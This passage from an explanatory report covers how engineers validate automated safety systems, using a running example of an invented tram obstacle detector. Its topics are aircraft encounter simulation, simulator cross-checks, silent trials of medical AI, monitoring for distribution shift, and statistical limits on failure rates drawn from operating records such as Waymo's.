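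The thirty billion simulated hours are about 2,500 times the recorded hours, but they provide less evidence than the same number of recorded hours would, because they mostly contain new combinations of patterns from the same tracks. More simulation reduces the random error in the comparison but cannot add patterns that the model lacks. Dean and colleagues list several such gaps. The model contains only pairs of aircraft, with at least one under air traffic control, and it may produce too few of the advisories that occur when aircraft level off near each other.

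### When people ignore the system

Every simulation of TCAS or ACAS X also needs a model of the pilot. In the standard model, the pilot begins to respond to a first advisory after five seconds and accelerates at 0.25 g. *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories* (Londner and Moss, 2017) examined how pilots responded in 80,955 encounters recorded by US radars. It counted a pilot as complying if the aircraft reached a vertical speed of at least 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds. Only 56% complied, and only 29% did when the advisory told the pilot to reverse an existing climb or descent.

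Many of these pilots had good reasons, such as seeing the other aircraft on a parallel approach. But compliance is related to danger, which complicates simulation. Londner and Moss ran nearly four million simulated encounters and estimated a higher risk when each encounter had its own probability of compliance than when they used an average, because pilots tended to be less likely to respond in the encounters where a response mattered most.

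An invented example shows how an average hides this. Without advisories, 1,000 encounters of a dangerous type would lead to 100 near-collisions, and 1,000 of a milder type would lead to 20. Assume that an obeyed advisory always prevents the near-collision. If pilots obey 40% of advisories in the dangerous encounters and 92% in the mild ones, about 62 near-collisions remain. An evaluator who used the average compliance of 66% for both types would predict only about 41.

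The study covered climb and descend advisories near large airports, so its percentages may not apply elsewhere. EUROCONTROL simulated both the standard pilot and one who never responds, which tests the extremes but not the link between compliance and danger. The tram detector brakes without waiting for the driver, but its simulation would have a similar problem if drivers began to rely on it and braked later, because the existing archive contains no examples of that behaviour.

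### Checking a simulator against a real run

Before trusting a simulated alternative, engineers can check that the simulator can reproduce what happened. They re-run the recorded event with the original software, measure how much the result differs from the real run, and vary the event only if the difference is small enough.

Simulation can fail to reproduce a system's behaviour even in a simple scene. In *Towards Cross-Verification and Use of Simulation in the Assessment of Automated Driving* (2019), Wagner, Groh and colleagues at BMW and the Technical University of Munich describe a test in which another car cut in front of an automated car travelling at 100 km/h and braked. They recorded both cars' movements with precise satellite positioning, then ran the same driving software in a simulator. The real car had only braked, but the simulated car reacted about one second earlier and moved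 into the left lane. The accident risk calculated for the simulation was less than a tenth of the figure for the real drive.

The team traced most of the difference to the real sensors' delay in measuring the other car's speed and direction. Converting the recording into a consistent scenario had removed that delay, so the simulated software received better information than the real car had. The real sensors had also placed the other car about 1.4 metres too far away, but at 100 km/h this explains only 0.05 seconds of the difference.

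Wagner and colleagues also simulated 300 variations of the cut-in. The calculated risks clustered around that of the re-simulated run, which they interpret as support for the method. But that run had the unrealistically low risk, and all 300 variations lacked the same delay. The team had proposed a sensor model to correct this but had not yet built it. For the tram, the equivalent check would be whether the detector first reports the boy at the same moment in the simulation as in the real clip, with camera and computer delays included.

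The truck developer Waabi applies paired tests on a much larger scale. It copies a moment from a real drive into its simulator, lets the simulated truck continue, and compares its path with the real one. Urtasun (2025), in *Simulator realism*, defines the result as

realism score = (1 − average relative distance) × 100

Urtasun, Waabi's founder, reports a score of 99.7%. She argues convincingly that matching individual events is a stricter test than comparing totals. A simulator could produce the right number of hard-braking events for the wrong reasons, such as braking for imaginary pedestrians instead of torn tyres on the road.

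Urtasun explains in TTNews' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results* that the score corresponds to an error of about 10 centimetres for every 30 metres travelled. The tests use snippets of about 20 seconds, in which a truck at 30 metres per second covers 600 metres. If the error grew in proportion to distance, it would reach about two metres.

An average can also hide a few serious mismatches. If 97% of snippets matched perfectly and the other 3% were wrong by a tenth of the distance travelled, the score would still be 99.7%. Waabi's published examples are lane changes, merges and a motorway exit, with scores between 99.0% and 99.8%. Jamie Shotton, chief scientist at the competitor Wayve, called the match a strong result but said its significance was unclear without technical details.

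A paired test compares the simulator with what the truck did. There is no recording of what would have happened if the truck had braked earlier, so even a perfect score leaves the simulator's prediction of that outcome untested. Engineers can partly test such predictions by staging events. During the development of ACAS Xa, pilots flew 279 scripted encounters, and the team used the data to correct and validate its simulation tools. The tram operator could drive repeatedly towards a dummy on a closed track, braking early on some runs and late on others, and check whether the simulator predicts both outcomes from the same starting point.

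### Does the simulator share the archive's gaps?

A simulator built from logs can leave out the same things the logs leave out. If the tram operator built one from its braking clips, the detector could pass millions of simulated trips that included no one like the man in dark clothes. Adding the random sample would help, but only to the extent that it contains such people.

Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* reports a broader objection to world models. Koopman asks, "You have AI talking to AI. Where's the ground truth?" Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, warns against using simulated data both to build and to validate these models. If a world model makes cyclists too easy to see at night, a car trained and tested in it could look safe but have trouble with real cyclists.

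Waymo replies with its safety record and says that its internal benchmarks show the highest realism to date. The safety record describes the whole service, so it is no better evidence for the simulator than for the Critic. The internal benchmarks would be better evidence if outsiders could examine them. Waymo answers more directly by using general video, which adds scenes its own cars never recorded. But this video contains no readings from Waymo's laser scanners, so the model has to infer what they would have measured. Waabi's paired tests provide real ground truth, but only for events its trucks have encountered.

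The objection matters less when engineers use a simulator to search for faults. They can investigate each failure it produces, and an unrealistic one wastes some of their time. The objection matters much more when a developer uses the absence of simulated failures as evidence of safety.

The aircraft encounter models also have gaps where their recordings do, but their results are more trustworthy than those from a generated street scene. A few measurable quantities describe the flight paths, whereas a camera image contains countless details that might affect a detector. Several organisations also checked the European encounters with independent simulators. Kochenderfer and colleagues warn that their model may need adjusting for unmanned aircraft, because almost all the recorded traffic had pilots on board.

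A tram operator could test whether its simulator can predict the detector's performance in conditions missing from the archive by withholding a condition that it has recorded. It might build the simulator without fog clips, use it to predict the detector's miss rate in fog, and then run the detector on the withheld clips. If the simulator predicted 5% and the real rate was 15%, the operator would have good reason not to rely on its predictions for unrecorded conditions such as snow.

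## Running a new model silently and monitoring it after release

The tram operator can check a simulator's prediction of how the detector will perform in snow by running the detector on trams in service when it snows, with its brake output disconnected. During this silent running, drivers brake as usual, so the detector's mistakes cannot hurt anyone. Hospitals test models in the same way before showing clinicians the results. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) calls the method a "silent trial", "silent evaluation" or "shadow trial", and describes the lack of local evidence on performance and safety as a major gap in medical AI.

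### From live images to a decision

For the tram, a silent run would go as follows.

1. The operator fixes the detector's version, the length of the run and the results that the detector must achieve to go live.
2. The detector runs on each tram's own computer and receives live camera images. Drivers cannot see its output.
3. The computer stores every output with its time, the software version and a note of any missing images. It saves video when the detector would have braked and the driver did not, when the driver braked hard, and at random moments.
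4. Reviewers label the saved video without seeing the detector's output, and a program compares their labels with the stored outputs.
5. The operator applies the rule from step 1. If the detector fails, engineers correct it and begin a new run.

Suppose the rule allows fewer than one unnecessary braking per 1,000 hours. A detector exactly at that limit would cause 300 a year across the fleet, adding 5% to the 6,000 hard brakings that drivers make now. The 100 trams run a combined 25,000 hours a month, so the same detector would produce about 25 in a month. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below the limit, the operator can accept at most 16 in a one-month run. The operator also has to fix the length of the run in advance, because engineers who could stop whenever the count looked low might pass a poor detector by luck.

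The rule also needs a limit on missed people, since a detector that never reports anything raises no false alarms. Silent running helps less with measuring misses, because the detector's output includes every false alarm from all 25,000 hours, but people whom both the detector and the driver miss can appear only in the random sample of 250 hours.

### What live inputs reveal

Replay uses files already collected and converted, whereas in a silent run the detector has to run on the tram's own computer and handle late or missing images, as well as current roadworks and weather.

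*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that performed well on past data but failed on new patients. The model uses ultrasound images to predict whether an infant's swollen kidney will need surgery. On past images, it had an AUROC of 0.90. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. From August to December 2020, a separate research team ran the model on new patients without showing clinicians its predictions. The AUROC fell to 0.50, and the model flagged every kidney as needing surgery.

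The team first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than before and more often had the blockage on the right side. Adding age and side to the model raised the AUROC only to 0.51. Most of the loss came from a change in file format, from JPEG to PNG. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs before giving them to the model, the AUROC rose to 0.85. Replaying the original files could not have exposed this fault, because they were already JPEGs.

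Kwong and colleagues had used the first trial to repair the model, so they retrained it on both datasets and ran a second trial on new patients, where the AUROC was 0.91. They had set the warning threshold beforehand, aiming to detect 90% of the kidneys that needed surgery. In the second trial, the model detected 97% of those kidneys and correctly cleared 54% of the others. With 75 scans of obstructed kidneys and 636 other scans, that means about 73 correct warnings and 290 false ones. The AUROC alone would not show how many warnings were false.

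*DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) reports smaller drops in performance for 12 models at Stanford Health Care. When a clinician orders a blood test, each model predicts whether a particular result will be abnormal, with the aim of avoiding tests whose results are predictable. The team developed the models on orders from 2015 to 2021, then ran them silently for five weeks in early 2023. All 12 AUROCs were lower on live data, by 0.01 to 0.08 and by 0.047 on average. The AUROC for sodium fell from 0.79 to 0.71, well beyond the margin of error. The one for calcium fell from 0.80 to 0.79, which could be chance.

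Corbin and colleagues suggest three reasons. Patients or their care may have changed since 2021. Some information that the research database showed as available when the clinician placed the order may not have been in the live record at that time. The team's translation between the two databases was also imperfect. The study did not measure how much each reason contributed, but the models scored higher when more of their inputs were available. A tram detector could have a similar problem if engineers trained it on speed logs that the workshop had corrected, because the live speed signal would still contain the errors.

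A silent trial can also expose a badly chosen test set. Corbin and colleagues give the example of developers who exclude patients for reasons that become known only after the model has made its prediction. Similarly, if the tram operator had dropped every clip that reviewers found too blurred to label, its test set would lack images that the live detector has to handle. Cloud computing for the Stanford trial cost less than $300, though the trial also needed staff to connect the systems. Corbin and colleagues recommend basing the final decision to go live on silent results where possible.

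### What silent trials leave out

Many silent trials collect weaker evidence than this. In 2026, *Nature Health* published a review of silent trials by Lana Tikhomirov of Adelaide University and colleagues. Its preprint, *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, covers 75 articles published between 2015 and 2025, selected from 891. The great majority reported technical scores such as AUROC and precision. Far fewer reported checking the model's outputs against a ground truth established in the clinic, and those checks varied widely in thoroughness. The articles also contained relatively little about how staff would use the model.

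Silent trials have no formal guidelines. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), Tikhomirov criticises trials that used measures with no clinical value or gave no details of performance in the clinic. Melissa McCradden, a co-author who leads a project to write guidelines, wants silent trials to become mandatory. A similarly weak check for the tram would be to score the detector against the driver's braking, which would hide anything they both missed.

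Even a thorough silent trial cannot show how people respond to a model, because nobody sees its output. Tram drivers might brake later once they know that the detector can brake for them, and standing passengers might fall when it does. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which AI assistance improved doctors' average performance on brain scans but also led them to change some decisions wrongly. A silent trial would have measured only the AI's own answers. A silent detector also doesn't affect its surroundings, so images recorded after it would have braked have the same limits as a replay.

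*AI as an intervention* (2025) suggests that the operator can narrow this gap by measuring something closely related to the outcome that matters during the silent trial. For the tram, this could be how many seconds earlier than the driver the detector would have braked. Measuring the effect itself requires a live model. Corbin and colleagues' software can show a model's advice in randomly chosen cases and withhold it in others. If a hospital shows a warning only above a risk threshold, researchers can also compare patients just above and just below it, who should be very similar apart from the warning. The tram operator could first connect the detector to the brakes on ten randomly chosen trams and leave it silent on the other 90.

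### Keeping a separate count for each situation

Even a long silent run can provide little evidence about how a component performs in fog. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) presents a method that counts the component's successes and failures separately for each combination of conditions, such as fog at dawn, and then combines the results according to how often each combination occurs.

For r successes and s failures in one situation, the method calculates

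expected success rate = (r + aW) / (r + s + W)

uncertainty = W / (r + s + W)

Here a is the success rate assumed before any data arrive, and W is the weight given to that assumption. Herd and colleagues use a = 0.5 and W = 2, which is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. If the conditions are uncertain, the method divides the evidence between them by probability. For example, if there is an 80% chance that a miss happened in clear weather and a 20% chance that it happened in fog, the method adds 0.8 failures to the clear-weather count and 0.2 to the fog count.

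They tried the method on a detector using 10,000 labelled images from BDD100K, a public driving dataset, rather than data from a silent run. These are some of the results for detecting people.

| Situation | Found | Missed | Expected success rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
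| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The overall figure does not show the low detection rate in fog. Combining the separate counts gives the same expected rate of 65.3% but about 21 times the uncertainty of the simple total, because it accounts for the poorly covered situations. Herd and colleagues treat fog at dawn or dusk as needing more testing. If the 22 people were independent cases, the data would already support a stronger conclusion, because the 95% interval for the detection rate would run from about 8% to 45%, well below the rate in clear weather. But several of them may have appeared in the same image, so the true interval is probably wider.

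The method depends on correct labels for the conditions. When the researchers deliberately moved results from clear days into the fog category, the estimate for fog rose. Because there were so few real fog cases, even a small amount of wrong data visibly changed the estimate. The method also can't account for situations that nobody defined or encountered.

Another limitation, especially after release, is that the method never discounts old evidence, so a new fault changes the cumulative detection rate slowly once the total is large. Suppose a tram detector has found 9,500 of 10,000 people, and a fault then lowers its detection rate from 95% to 75%. After 500 more people, the cumulative rate would still be 94%. The operator therefore needs separate figures for recent weeks.

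### Checking inputs in service

The quickest checks after release need no labels. The tram's computer can test whether images arrive on time, whether the picture has frozen and whether the rails appear in their usual place. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, recommend monitoring the sensor data, the surrounding conditions, the flow of data, the model (including its delays) and its outputs. Monitors have to compare data over both short and long periods, because some changes are sudden, such as a lighting failure in a warehouse where a robot works, while others take weeks, such as the growth of crops around a farm robot.

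Out-of-distribution detection means identifying individual inputs unlike the model's training data. One simple method flags an input as possibly unfamiliar when the highest probability the classifier assigns to any answer is low. This fails when the classifier assigns a high probability to a wrong answer. Another method uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. An autoencoder trained on familiar images usually rebuilds unfamiliar ones badly, so a large difference between the original and the copy can trigger an alert. Hodge and colleagues' review cites a comparison of several scoring methods in which none was best for every dataset and model, although the highest-probability method did best overall.

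The review warns that unfamiliar inputs are not necessarily unsafe. A robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings may trigger an alert in a building with black ones, even though ceiling colour is irrelevant to its task. Assuming that familiar inputs are safe is more dangerous, and the man in dark clothes would probably trigger no alert here either.

Hodge and colleagues call for measurable requirements, such as a maximum rate of false alerts at a stated detection rate. A tram monitor that processes 15 frames a second and wrongly flags 1% of them would produce 540 false alerts an hour. Requiring several flagged frames in a row before raising an alert would remove many of these, but neighbouring frames are so similar that the same error often recurs from one to the next. Their review also found that few papers report how long their methods take to run, and even fewer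 report the longest possible time, which is what matters if the tram has to brake.

### Testing for a shift

A gradual change may be invisible in any single image, so engineers also compare whole collections of images. Hodge and colleagues distinguish several types of distribution shift. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct answer for a given input does not, as when winter brings more dark images. In a label shift, the mix of correct answers changes, as when a street festival brings more people onto the track. In a concept shift, the correct answer for a given input changes, as when the tram operator decides that people standing within half a metre of the rails now count as obstacles.

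The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is a common way to compare two samples of a measured quantity, such as image brightness. For every value x, a program calculates the share of each sample at or below x. The statistic is the largest difference between the two shares:

D = max over x of |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

where F₁(x) and F₂(x) are the shares in the two samples. D runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for samples that don't overlap. With large samples of n and m independent values, a difference is significant at the 5% level if

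D > 1.36 × √((n + m) / (n × m))

Suppose the operator takes one image from each of 1,000 trips last November and 1,000 trips this November. The limit is then about 0.061. If 20% of the old images and 30% of the new ones are darker than a certain level, D is at least 0.10, which is above the limit, so the test detects a shift. The cause might be a dirty lens, a camera update or a cloudier month. Comparing the same month in both years avoids an alert every autumn.

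This result does not show that the detector has become less accurate. If it misses 5% of people in both dark and bright images, its overall miss rate stays at 5%. If it misses 20% in dark images and 5% in bright ones, the overall rate rises from 8% to 9.5%, assuming that people appear equally often in both. Like the chi-squared test, this test flags trivial differences in very large samples. With 100,000 independent images from each month, the limit falls to about 0.006. Conversely, a new definition of an obstacle could make many of the detector's answers wrong without changing the brightness.

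El Arab and colleagues report similar mismatches in medicine. One study they reviewed found clinically meaningful changes in the data without an obvious fall in overall performance. In another, a model still ranked patients fairly well by risk, but its predicted probabilities had become less accurate. A hospital that tracked only the AUROC could miss that loss of accuracy, because the AUROC depends only on the ranking.

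### Performance indicators and late answers

Measuring accuracy directly requires labels, which often arrive late. For example, a model can predict at discharge whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days, but nobody can score the prediction until the 30 days have passed. Corbin and colleagues' system stores each prediction with its time and inputs, and a separate program checks the records later and adds the outcome once it is known. Some outcomes never become known. If clinicians cancel tests because a model indicates that the results are predictable, the hospital never gets the results it needs to check the model in those cases. This is one form of the feedback loop described earlier.

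Collisions clearly matter, but they are a poor measure because they are too rare to give an early warning. Perren, Reed and colleagues (2022) propose using data from automated vehicles in service to calculate safety performance indicators. In *PPR2020 In-use monitoring of AVs*, their report for the British transport research organisation TRL, they argue that a single measure based on traffic safety statistics is not enough, and that monitoring also needs leading indicators. A leading indicator measures something that tends to precede harm, while a lagging indicator counts harm that has already occurred. The tram operator might use the following indicators.

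| Indicator | Type | Typical delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images processed on time | Leading | Seconds | Contains no information about accuracy |
| Unnecessary automatic brakings per 1,000 hours | Lagging for passengers who fall, otherwise leading | Days | Does not count missed people |
| Misses in hard-braking clips | Leading | Weeks | Depends on the driver noticing the obstacle |
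| Misses in the random sample | Leading | Months or years | Very few cases |
| Collisions and injuries | Lagging | Years | Too rare to show a trend |

No row can replace the others. A detector that became less sensitive would improve the second indicator while making the third and fourth worse.

Monitoring also needs an agreed response to each result. Depending on the alert, Hodge and colleagues suggest calling a human operator, switching to a safe mode with reduced performance, or retraining the model and updating its safety case. The tram operator has an unusually simple safe mode, because it can disconnect the detector from the brakes and return it to silent running. The operator would have to warn the drivers at once, since some may have come to rely on automatic braking.

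Few publications describe experience with these arrangements. El Arab and colleagues found only 18 relevant studies of medical AI after development, and only some of them involved direct monitoring in service. Most of the studies came from high-income countries, and many covered radiology.

### How long a doubled miss rate can go unnoticed

In the invented archive, the detector missed 300 obstacles in the braking clips and three in the random sample. If the released version starts with the same rates, the braking clips will contain about 25 misses a month. If that rate later doubled, the operator would probably notice from one month of labelled footage. Fewer than one month in 200 would have 40 or more misses at the old rate, compared with more than nine in ten at the doubled rate.

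The random sample is much slower to show a change, although it is the only source for obstacles that the driver also failed to brake for. It yields an expected three misses a year at the old rate and six if the rate doubles. But the Poisson distribution gives an 8.4% chance of six or more misses in a year at the old rate. An alarm set at six would also fail to go off in about 45% of years with a doubled rate. Raising the threshold to seven would cut false alarms to 3.4% of years but leave a doubling undetected in about 61%.

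Each miss in the 1% sample represents about 100 in service, so if misses doubled, there would be about 300 more a year, or 25 a month.

The operator can find more of these misses without paying for a larger sample by taking most of its 3,000 hours from situations where misses are most likely. Suppose earlier tests, broken down by situation, indicate that 80% of these misses occur in 10% of service, such as dark, wet stretches near stops. Those 30,000 hours would contain 240 of the estimated 300 misses. If the operator sampled 2,500 of those hours at random and took the other 500 from the rest of service, it would find about 20 misses a year in the high-risk hours, or five every three months.

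| Plan for 3,000 hours of review a year | Misses expected at the old rate | Alarm at | Chance of a false alarm within a year | Chance of detecting a doubled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sampling, checked yearly | 3 a year | 6 | 8.4% | 55% after 12 months |
| Targeted sampling, checked every three months | 5 every three months | 11 | 5.4% | 42% after 3 months, 66% after 6 months |

The targeted plan is more likely to detect the doubling in six months than equal sampling is in a year, and it raises fewer false alarms. These figures assume that the rate doubles at the start of a checking period and that reviewers label the footage immediately. If labelling takes two months, the operator learns of the problem two months later.

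The improvement also depends on choosing the right hours. The remaining 270,000 hours contain about 60 misses a year, so a sample of 500 of them would contain about 0.1 misses on average. Even if low sun on summer mornings increased the number of misses in these hours tenfold, the sample would contain only about one miss a year. The operator would have to rely on the braking clips and driver reports to find that fault, and then move some of its sampling to those mornings. To calculate the fleet's overall miss rate, it must also count each miss from the high-risk hours as 12 and each miss from the rest as 540.

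## Calculating how much past operation can prove

Suppose the next version of the invented tram detector runs silently on all 100 trams for a year, a total of 300,000 hours, without a dangerous miss, meaning a failure to report a person on the track in time for the tram to stop. This record limits how high the rate of dangerous misses can plausibly be, but it does not show that the rate is zero. A detector that averaged one dangerous miss per million hours would still have about a three in four chance of completing the year without one.

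### From a clean record to a limit

If failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of having none in T hours is

P(no failures) = e^(−λT)

The higher the rate, the luckier a clean record would be. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which the chance of such luck falls to 5%. Solving e^(−λT) = 0.05 gives λT = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so

95% upper limit on the rate ≈ 3/T

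For the tram, the limit is 3/300,000, or one dangerous miss per 100,000 hours, so the fleet could still have three a year. To show a rate below one in 10 million hours, the operator would need 30 million hours without a dangerous miss, which would take the whole fleet 100 years. Any failure during the trial would make it longer.

| Dangerous misses in the trial | 95% upper limit | Fleet-years needed to show 1 in 10 million hours |
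|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/T | 100 |
| 1 | 4.7/T | 158 |
| 2 | 6.3/T | 210 |
| 5 | 10.5/T | 350 |

A good detector can also fail such a test by bad luck. A detector whose true failure rate is half the limit would get through the trial without a failure only 22% of the time, and one whose rate is a tenth of the limit would do so 74% of the time. A failure-free trial is therefore a realistic goal only for a detector whose failure rate is far below the limit.

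Road deaths are the best-known case. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, asked how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show they are as safe as human drivers. They used the 2013 US death rate, which *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by this rate gives 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death.

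### Waymo's 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven about that far without a human driver, covering 271.3 million miles according to Waymo's published safety data. Even with no deaths, the upper limit on the death rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is no better than the human rate.

At least one person has died. *Data*, a June 2026 newspaper article from Arizona, describes a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was hit by another vehicle. Counting this death alone would raise the limit to about 1.7. It is debatable whether the death should count as a software failure, so an assessor needs a rule for such cases before seeing the data. Waymo acknowledges that it has too few miles to compare deaths separately.

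Injuries are frequent enough to compare. The expected numbers below are for average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. Some are recalculated from the published differences and percentages.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
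| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% |

Waymo's crash counts come from the reports it must file with the federal road-safety regulator, and include crashes in which another driver was at fault. The human rates come from police reports and mileage for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury rate because the regulator estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. It does not correct the serious-injury rate in this way, which if anything favours the human drivers.

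The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Although Waymo had only three serious crashes, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 85% to 99%. Comparing rates of a fairly common event can therefore give a clear answer long before a trial could show that the death rate is very low.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, checked Waymo's crash rate independently. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. The researchers read the crash reports and judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. They counted 64, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

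The precision of a comparison between Waymo and human drivers depends mainly on the number of crashes in the smaller group. With 64 crashes, allowing for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere between roughly 60% and 75%, and more human data would hardly narrow that range. Jalopnik's *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers* is therefore mistaken in objecting that Waymo's sample is tiny beside the 222 billion miles of human driving.

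Other critics question whether the comparison is fair. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, points out that the average human driver includes people who are tired, distracted or impaired. In the IIHS study, half of the Waymo crashes happened on streets with speed limits below 25 mph, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes, and slower crashes tend to cause milder injuries.

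Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the objection that many human drivers have old cars, so Waymo's lower accident rate may mostly reflect automatic emergency braking. An insurance study largely answers this objection, although Waymo took part in it. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than drivers of recent cars, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

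The most important criticism is that software updates can add defects. Koopman, in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, estimated that Waymo would need perhaps 20 years without a death to show that its cars are no worse than the average US driver. That estimate is out of date, because Waymo gave about 50,000 rides a week then and gives more than 500,000 now. But Koopman noted that it assumed no update ever introduced a new defect, which he considers unrealistic.

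Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions because separate figures would be less precise. The results are therefore strong evidence that the service has caused fewer injuries than human drivers would have, but weaker evidence about the current version. Outsiders can't repeat the calculation for other companies, since IIHS found that only Waymo discloses its driverless mileage.

### Four ways to get too low a limit

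The 3/T formula is correct only if the component and its conditions stay the same, failures are independent, and somebody notices every failure. Each of these assumptions could be false in the tram trial.

If the operator updated the detector every three months, the latest version would have only 75,000 hours of its own operation. Its limit would be one dangerous miss in 25,000 hours instead of one in 100,000.

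The limit also applies only to the mix of conditions in the trial. Suppose that 400 of the 300,000 hours were in fog after dark. With no dangerous misses in those hours, the upper limit on the rate in such fog is about one per 130 hours. If a new riverside line raised operation in such fog to 4,000 hours a year, the record could not rule out 30 dangerous misses a year in those conditions alone.

Failures can also come in groups. Low sun on one wet bend might blind the detector on ten trams in succession. If every failure came in a group of ten, a year with no dangerous misses would put the limit at three groups a year. That is 30 dangerous misses, or one in 10,000 hours.

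Unnoticed failures are the biggest problem for the tram. If the component misses a person and the driver doesn't brake hard, reviewers can find the miss only in the 3,000 randomly selected hours. Finding no misses in those hours puts an upper limit of one per 1,000 hours on the rate, so the fleet could have had up to 300 such misses in its "clean" year. The operator can count the full 300,000 hours as evidence only for people the drivers braked hard for.

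### Starting from what the assessor already believes

An assessor usually has other evidence besides the trial, such as earlier tests or experience with similar systems. Bayesian inference combines this evidence with the trial results. It starts with a prior, which gives a probability to every possible failure rate. It then raises the probability of rates that make the observed record likely.

Few people can justify a complete prior. An assessor may have good reasons to be 75% sure that the tram detector's rate is at most one in a million hours, but no reason to divide that 75% in any particular way among the rates up to that limit. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports. A calculation then finds which of the priors consistent with those beliefs gives the lowest confidence in the safety claim.

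Suppose the claim is that the rate is at most b, here one in 100,000 hours. The assessor has a prior confidence of θ that the rate is at most ε, here one in a million hours. The worst prior puts all of θ exactly at ε, because a clean record is least likely there among the rates that the belief allows. It puts the rest just above b, because there a clean record is most likely among the unacceptable rates. After T clean hours, the lowest possible confidence is

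confidence = θe^(−εT) / (θe^(−εT) + (1 − θ)e^(−bT))

| Confidence before the trial that the rate is at most 1 in a million hours | Lowest confidence after 300,000 clean hours that it is at most 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 62% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 75% | 98% |

The first row shows why the 95% in the 3/T formula is not the probability that the detector meets the limit. An assessor who had good reasons to doubt the detector should still have doubts after a year without failures.

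Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that the method is conservative only relative to the stated beliefs, the evidence, the claim and the statistical model. If the model wrongly assumes that failures are independent, the reported confidence can be too high.

Salako and Zhao allow for doubt about whether failures are independent. Their model has one probability for a failure and another for a failure that follows a failure. They found that when an assessor has such doubts, a very long record with no observed failures can reduce confidence, because the tests may have been unrepresentatively easy or the checks may have missed failures.

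A simplified version for the tram shows the effect. Suppose the assessor is initially 75% confident that the rate is one in a million hours and 20% confident that it is just above one in 100,000. The remaining 5% is for an unacceptable detector whose failures the trial could not reveal, so its record would stay clean however long the trial lasted.

| Clean hours | Confidence that the detector is acceptable |
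|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 300,000 | 90% |
| 3 million | 43% |

Even the good detector should have failed about three times in 3 million hours, so a record of that length with no failures is a reason to suspect that the trial was flawed. In some of Salako and Zhao's cases, a record with a few failures supports more confidence than one with none, because the failures make a flawed trial less likely.

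The decline does not occur if the system may be free of faults, since a perfect system would also have a clean record. But doubt about independence still limits confidence. If an assessor is 70% sure that a simple nuclear protection system has no faults and sees a 10% chance that its results are positively correlated, worst-case confidence can never exceed about 87.5%. Salako and Zhao don't think it is realistic to believe that an automated driving system, which depends on imperfect machine learning, may be free of faults.

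### Carrying evidence into new conditions

Operators often have a long record from old conditions and a short one from new conditions. Assessors often either count the old record in full or discard it, according to *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026). The paper uses conservative Bayesian inference to give the old record partial credit.

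In its example, an automated car moves from winter to summer driving in the same city, with the same software. The assessor is 80% sure, for each season, that the car fails in at most one in 10,000 scenarios, and 90% sure that it is no more likely to fail in summer than in winter. The claim is that the car fails in at most one in 1,000 summer scenarios.

With 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the published confidence is 0.844. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to about 0.899. By the paper's estimate, 1,000 winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones, so a winter scenario is worth roughly an eighth of a summer one. The gain levels off as the winter record grows.

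These figures are probably higher than the lowest confidence the stated beliefs allow. The following prior also fits those beliefs, and it gives a confidence of only 0.847 with both records. A similar prior gives 0.827 with the summer record alone.

| Possible truth about the car | Belief before driving | Belief after 1,000 winter and 200 summer scenarios without failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fails in 1 in 10,000 scenarios in both seasons | 70% | 84.7% |
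| Never fails in winter, but fails in just over 1 in 1,000 in summer | 10% | 11.2% |
| Fails in just over 1 in 1,000 in both seasons | 10% | 4.1% |
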